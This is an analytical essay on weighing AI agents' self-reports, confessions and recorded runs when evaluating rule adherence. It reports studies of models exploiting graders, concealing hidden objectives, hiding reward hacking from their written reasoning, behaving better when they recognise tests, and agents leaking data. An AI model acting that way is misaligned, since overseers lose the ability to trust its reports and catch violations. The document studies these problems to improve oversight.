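OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to be more candid. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking gave its main answer, OpenAI prompted it to write a "confession" listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it had followed each one. A separate grader rewarded the confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the main answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those counts, which were wrong, then reported in its confession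 that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time. If that is a share of all cases, as the wording suggests, the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of cases, but 44% if it did so in a tenth. An evaluator comparing agents needs to know the share of violations that each agent fails to confess.

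The training did not require anyone to know the right answer, because the grader judged how well the confession supported its claims with evidence. When OpenAI tested weak graders, the model learned to exploit the one scoring its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate because admitting the exploit was an easy way to earn the separate reward for confessing. In a later explanation that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that lets wrongdoers turn themselves in and still keep their gains.

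That protection would weaken if buyers started choosing the agent that reported the fewest violations. Developers would then have a reason to sell models that reported fewer violations, whether or not those models broke fewer rules.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that training models on 770 examples of admitting factual errors made them much more likely to admit to a hidden objective when questioned, even when instructed to conceal it. The objective was written in their instructions, so the models had to be willing to reveal it but did not have to discover anything about themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can predict its own conduct.

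OpenAI reports that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error the model had not noticed. Confessions would probably miss leaks the agent did not notice, such as Claude's visit to the subscription help guide. They look more promising for the rule violations in Unfinished-Bench, where the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it. OpenAI describes its work as a small proof of concept, and an evaluator could test it further by checking confessions against the Unfinished-Bench tool logs.

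The agent must still be run before it can confess, but its confession could save people from reading long logs, especially where a rule is too vague for code to check, such as one against misleading a customer.

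## How much weight a self-report should get

An evaluator will often have both a model's answers about the customer-data rule and some recorded runs. How much the answers should count in a combined score depends on how well each measure predicts conduct in real work and how much the two overlap. The calculations below use illustrative inputs, because nobody has measured all of them on one set of agents.

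### What answers add to a behavioural test

Put the self-report S, the score B from a behavioural test and the agent's later conduct on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let r_S and r_B be the validities of the self-report and the test, and r_SB the correlation between them. In the weighted sum that best predicts conduct, the self-report's weight is

(r_S − r_B × r_SB) / (1 − r_SB²)

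Swapping S and B in the same formula gives the test's weight. The product r_B × r_SB is the correlation the self-report would have with conduct if it contained no information about conduct beyond what the test provides. The self-report therefore gets weight only to the extent that its actual correlation with conduct is higher than that.

Suppose the test has a validity of 0.60 and the self-report 0.24. (Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.24 when models had seen the exact test items, although theirs compares situations within a model.)

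| Correlation between self-report and test | Weight of self-report | Weight of test | Joint validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.575 | 0.61 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | −0.19 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The self-report's incremental validity is how much adding it to the test improves prediction beyond the test's own 0.60. In the second row, the improvement is only 0.01, which raises the chance that a top-half scorer behaves better than average by about half a percentage point, to 71%.

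If answers and test results agreed only because both reflect how well an agent keeps rules, their correlation would be 0.24 × 0.60, or about 0.14. A higher correlation means they have another cause in common, and evaluation awareness is an obvious candidate. A model that recognises tests may give better answers and behave better in staged runs without behaving any better at work. In the last row, the overlap is so large that good answers suggest an inflated test result, so the formula gives them a negative weight.

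Giving self-reports too much weight is worse than ignoring them. With a correlation of 0.20 between self-reports and the test, an evaluator who averaged the two would get a validity of 0.54, which is lower than that of the test alone.

Evaluators can't easily estimate the right weight from data either. With 25 models, the standard error of the 0.125 weight is about 0.17, and an evaluator would need roughly 330 models for an 80% chance of distinguishing that weight from zero. Intuition may not help much. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made a series of choices and wrote a prompt describing what they wanted. One AI agent then worked from the prompt and another from the choices. When people picked one of the two agents to decide for them, they chose the better-performing one no more reliably than chance. They were judging evidence about themselves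 rather than about an AI model, but the result is a reason to distrust weights set by intuition.

### A self-report measured in observed acts

The value of a questionnaire is easier to grasp as the number of recorded acts it could replace. Suppose that a single act, such as the handling of one tempting email, correlates λ with the agent's underlying adherence. If two acts have nothing in common except that adherence, they correlate at λ² with each other. The earlier formula for averaging then gives the correlation between adherence and the average of k acts as

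λ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)λ²))

Solving for k shows how many acts match a self-report with validity v:

k = [v² / (1 − v²)] ÷ [λ² / (1 − λ²)]

Each bracket is a signal-to-noise ratio. These ratios add when the measures have independent errors, so an evaluator can count the self-report as k more acts in the record.

With λ at 0.30, a self-report with a validity of 0.40 is worth 1.9 observed acts, and one with a validity of 0.24 is worth 0.6. The table shows how well self-reports and observed acts together would track adherence.

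| Acts recorded | Acts alone | With a self-report of validity 0.24 | With a self-report of validity 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A self-report is therefore most useful to someone who has almost no record of the agent's conduct. After 20 observed acts, even the better questionnaire adds very little.

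Per token, though, it could be a bargain, because a questionnaire uses far fewer tokens than even one run. But an evaluator can get that bargain only once. Giving the questionnaire again mostly repeats its errors, while another run in a new situation brings new information. (Another run in the same situation brings much less, so it shouldn't count as a full act.)

The number of observed acts a self-report should count for also varies with the norm and the question. By the same conversion, the matched questions that Kocielnik and colleagues asked in separate conversations would count for about four acts for honesty and none for sycophancy. Mahajan and colleagues let Llama 3.1 405B stay neutral on abstract questions, which would raise what its answers count for from less than half an act to nearly ten. These conversions are rough, because the correlations are all within individual models and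 none involves tools, but they still show that a weight validated for one norm or answer format can't simply be reused for another.

### Predicting choices from statements and from other choices

Two studies from 2026 compared models' stated preferences with those implied by their choices, and tested which better accounts for their decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and let them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, each model estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers used these estimates and the decisions to infer how heavily each model penalized a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They also asked each model to state those penalties.

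To see how stated and actual costs can conflict, leave deferral aside. A model that minimises expected cost diagnoses an illness when

probability of illness > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed illness)

If a model says that missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should diagnose at any probability above 10%. If it behaves as though missing one is only twice as bad, it waits until the probability reaches 33%. For a patient with a 20% chance of illness, anyone relying on the model's stated ratio would wrongly expect a diagnosis. These ratios are invented, but the models in the study often stated a higher ratio than their decisions implied.

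The table gives the share of each model's decisions that the different sets of costs correctly predicted.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the particular case | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs were right less often than random picks among the three options, which would be right 33% of the time. Asking about the particular case, as the compatibility principle recommends, made two models' statements slightly more accurate and DeepSeek's less accurate.

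The last column overstates how well the fitted costs match the models' decisions, because the researchers had fitted the costs to those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in certain conditions, which makes their decisions easy to fit. The fitted costs changed with the prompt. When the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the case, the model acted as if deferring had become more costly. So a record of conduct under one prompt may not describe the same model under another.

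*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested predictions in new situations. Three open models played games with a scripted partner in which they could contribute to a common pot, pay to avert a shared loss, or draw on a resource that could run out. They also made one-shot choices in 15 exercises, such as dividing tokens between themselves and someone else. The researchers used both sets of choices to estimate how much weight each model put on its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality and the environment.

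The models appeared to value a partner's earnings about as much as their own in the exercises, but gave them close to zero weight in the games. Planning ahead can't fully explain the difference, because it persisted in the final round, when no later moves remained. In every combination of model and game, the model earned more for itself in that round than predicted from the exercises.

The researchers then gave the models personas with 23 different sets of priorities. Preferences estimated in one game generally tracked those estimated in another at least nearly as well as the persona's own instructions did. They were also a better guide than the exercises, most clearly on how much a persona cared about money and the environment. Of the three games, conduct in the shared-loss game best predicted conduct in the other two, possibly because it has features in common with both.

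These results favour giving past conduct more weight than stated or one-shot preferences, but part of the advantage may come from the games' shared format. In all three games the models chose a number from 0 to 10 each round, so the games resemble each other more than they resemble the exercises. An agent's record in a simulated company would have a similar advantage over a questionnaire only if the simulation resembled the agent's real work.

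Unlike those two studies, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required models to perform the tasks they chose. It tested 20 leading models and found that they all had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. Better evidence about preferences may therefore do little to help a buyer choose between models.

### Admissions count for more than denials

Almost every model gives the good answer when asked about a rule, so a good answer is less informative than a bad one. A regression weight misses this difference because it counts each point up or down the same.

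Suppose that 10% of agents are violators, which here means that they break the customer-data rule often enough to matter. Asked whether they would break it, 95% of the violators deny it, and so do 99% of the agents that keep the rule. The probability that an agent is a violator is then

after a denial: 0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 9.6%

after an admission: 0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 36%

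An admission more than triples the probability that an agent is a violator, while a denial barely changes it. Across all the agents, the correlation between admitting and being a violator is only about 0.10, because admissions are rare. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation would drop the question and lose the few informative answers.

An admission still isn't proof. Out of 1,000 such agents, 14 would admit that they might break the rule, and nine of those 14 would actually keep it. Rejecting all 14 would remove only five of the 100 violators. It makes more sense to record extra runs of the agents that admit something, especially in the situations they name. If an agent says it would probably send the file when the deadline is close and the policy is in a separate folder, the evaluator can build that scenario next.

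Automatic rejection would also make admissions uninformative, because it would give developers a reason to train models never to admit anything. Once violators denied violations as often as other agents, an admission would leave the probability of a violation at 10%.

### What a clean record can show

Clean runs are evidence of adherence, and their strength grows with their number. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

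upper limit on the violation rate = 3 / n

An evaluator who sees no violations in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If an agent completed each of the 97 scenarios in Unfinished-Bench once without a violation, the upper limit would be about 3%. The true rate may be much lower in either case.

An agent's denial that it breaks a rule is weak evidence compared with a long record of observed runs without a violation. Suppose violators break the rule in 5% of runs and other agents never do, and that 95% of violators and 99% of other agents deny breaking it. Each clean run multiplies the odds that an agent is a violator by 0.95. A denial multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so it is slightly weaker evidence than one clean run. Fifty clean runs would lower the probability that an agent is a violator from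 10% to under 1%.

The runs have to be independent, and repeated runs of one scenario usually aren't. If an evaluator runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the results of repeats correlate at 0.5, then the 300 runs carry about as much information as

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent ones. The limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. An agent that always behaves the same way in a given scenario would in effect have been through only 30 runs, which gives a limit of about 10%.

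The limit also applies only to the kind of situation the evaluator sampled. If the user stated the rule in all 300 runs, the limit does not cover rules that the agent has to find in a document.

### Averages and hurdles

A weighted average lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another, which personnel psychologists call compensatory scoring. The alternative is a hurdle, a minimum that candidates must reach on one measure regardless of their results on the others. The figures below are invented.

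| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable answers | 98% | 70% |
| Keeps the rule in recorded runs | 70% | 95% |
| Average of the two | 84% | 82.5% |
| Keeps the rule in at least 90% of runs | No | Yes |

The average ranks agent A above B, although A breaks the rule six times as often. Giving the answers less weight would correct this ranking, but if they have any weight, an agent can still make up for slightly worse conduct with better answers. Requiring a minimum conduct score prevents this for agents that fall below it.

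A well-weighted average is better for someone who only wants the best forecast of conduct, because a hurdle discards information, such as whether an agent just failed or failed badly. A hurdle suits a company that can't accept the bad result under any circumstances, for example if a single leak of patient records would break the law. The same reasoning applies across norms, so an agent's excellent record of reporting unfinished work shouldn't compensate for sending out customer files.

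Good agents can also fail a hurdle by chance. Suppose a company requires 300 runs without a violation. An agent that breaks the rule once in 100 runs has a 5% chance of passing, but one that breaks it once in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing. Allowing one violation cuts the better agent's chance of failing to 4% and raises the worse agent's chance of passing to 20%. Where to set the hurdle depends on whether failing a good agent or passing a bad one would harm the company more.

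Employers who screen applicants with a series of pass-or-fail tests often put the cheapest test first, to save money on the later ones. If AI agents were screened this way, starting with a questionnaire would mainly eliminate models that admit to faults. It would be better to pass or fail agents on their recorded conduct, and to use their answers beforehand to decide which situations need the most runs. The answers could also break a tie between agents that pass, but a self-report that counts as much as two observed acts adds almost nothing to 300 runs without a violation.

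### When the score becomes a target

All of these weights assume that developers aren't trying to raise the score. Once buyers rank agents by a questionnaire, developers can train their models to answer it better, and some will do more of this than others. Suppose the extra points from such training have a standard deviation of g, measured in standard deviations of the original scores, and are unrelated to conduct. The questionnaire's validity falls from r to

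r / √(1 + g²)

A validity of 0.40 drops to 0.28 when g is 1 and to 0.18 when g is 2. Measured in acts, as before, the self-report's value falls from 1.9 to 0.9 and then to 0.3. If the least careful developers train hardest on the questionnaire, validity falls faster and could become negative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case where training put pressure on a model's account of itself. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

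| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A scorer who relied on the model's reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, but the model's solutions suggested that it had increased. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though the runs were small. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

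Written reasoning, like questionnaire answers, is text in which a model can reveal what it is doing. Buyers affect a model only through what its developer decides to train, so their pressure is weaker than direct training pressure and might change self-reports more slowly. The effect would probably still be in the same direction, because changing what a model says about a rule is usually easier than changing how it acts on a long task.

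Behavioural tests lose validity too once developers train models on them. A model can learn the published scenarios, or learn to recognise staged companies, and behave well only in those settings. Evaluators can slow the decline by writing new scenarios and keeping them private. They should also recalculate how much weight self-reports and tests get for each new generation of models, using logs of real work as the criterion.

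The closest equivalent of Google's policy for self-reports would be to leave them out of the ranking and use them only to decide which runs to record. Developers would then gain less by training models to hide their faults. A model that admitted a fault would be tested more, but if it kept the rule in those runs, the admission would not lower its ranking.
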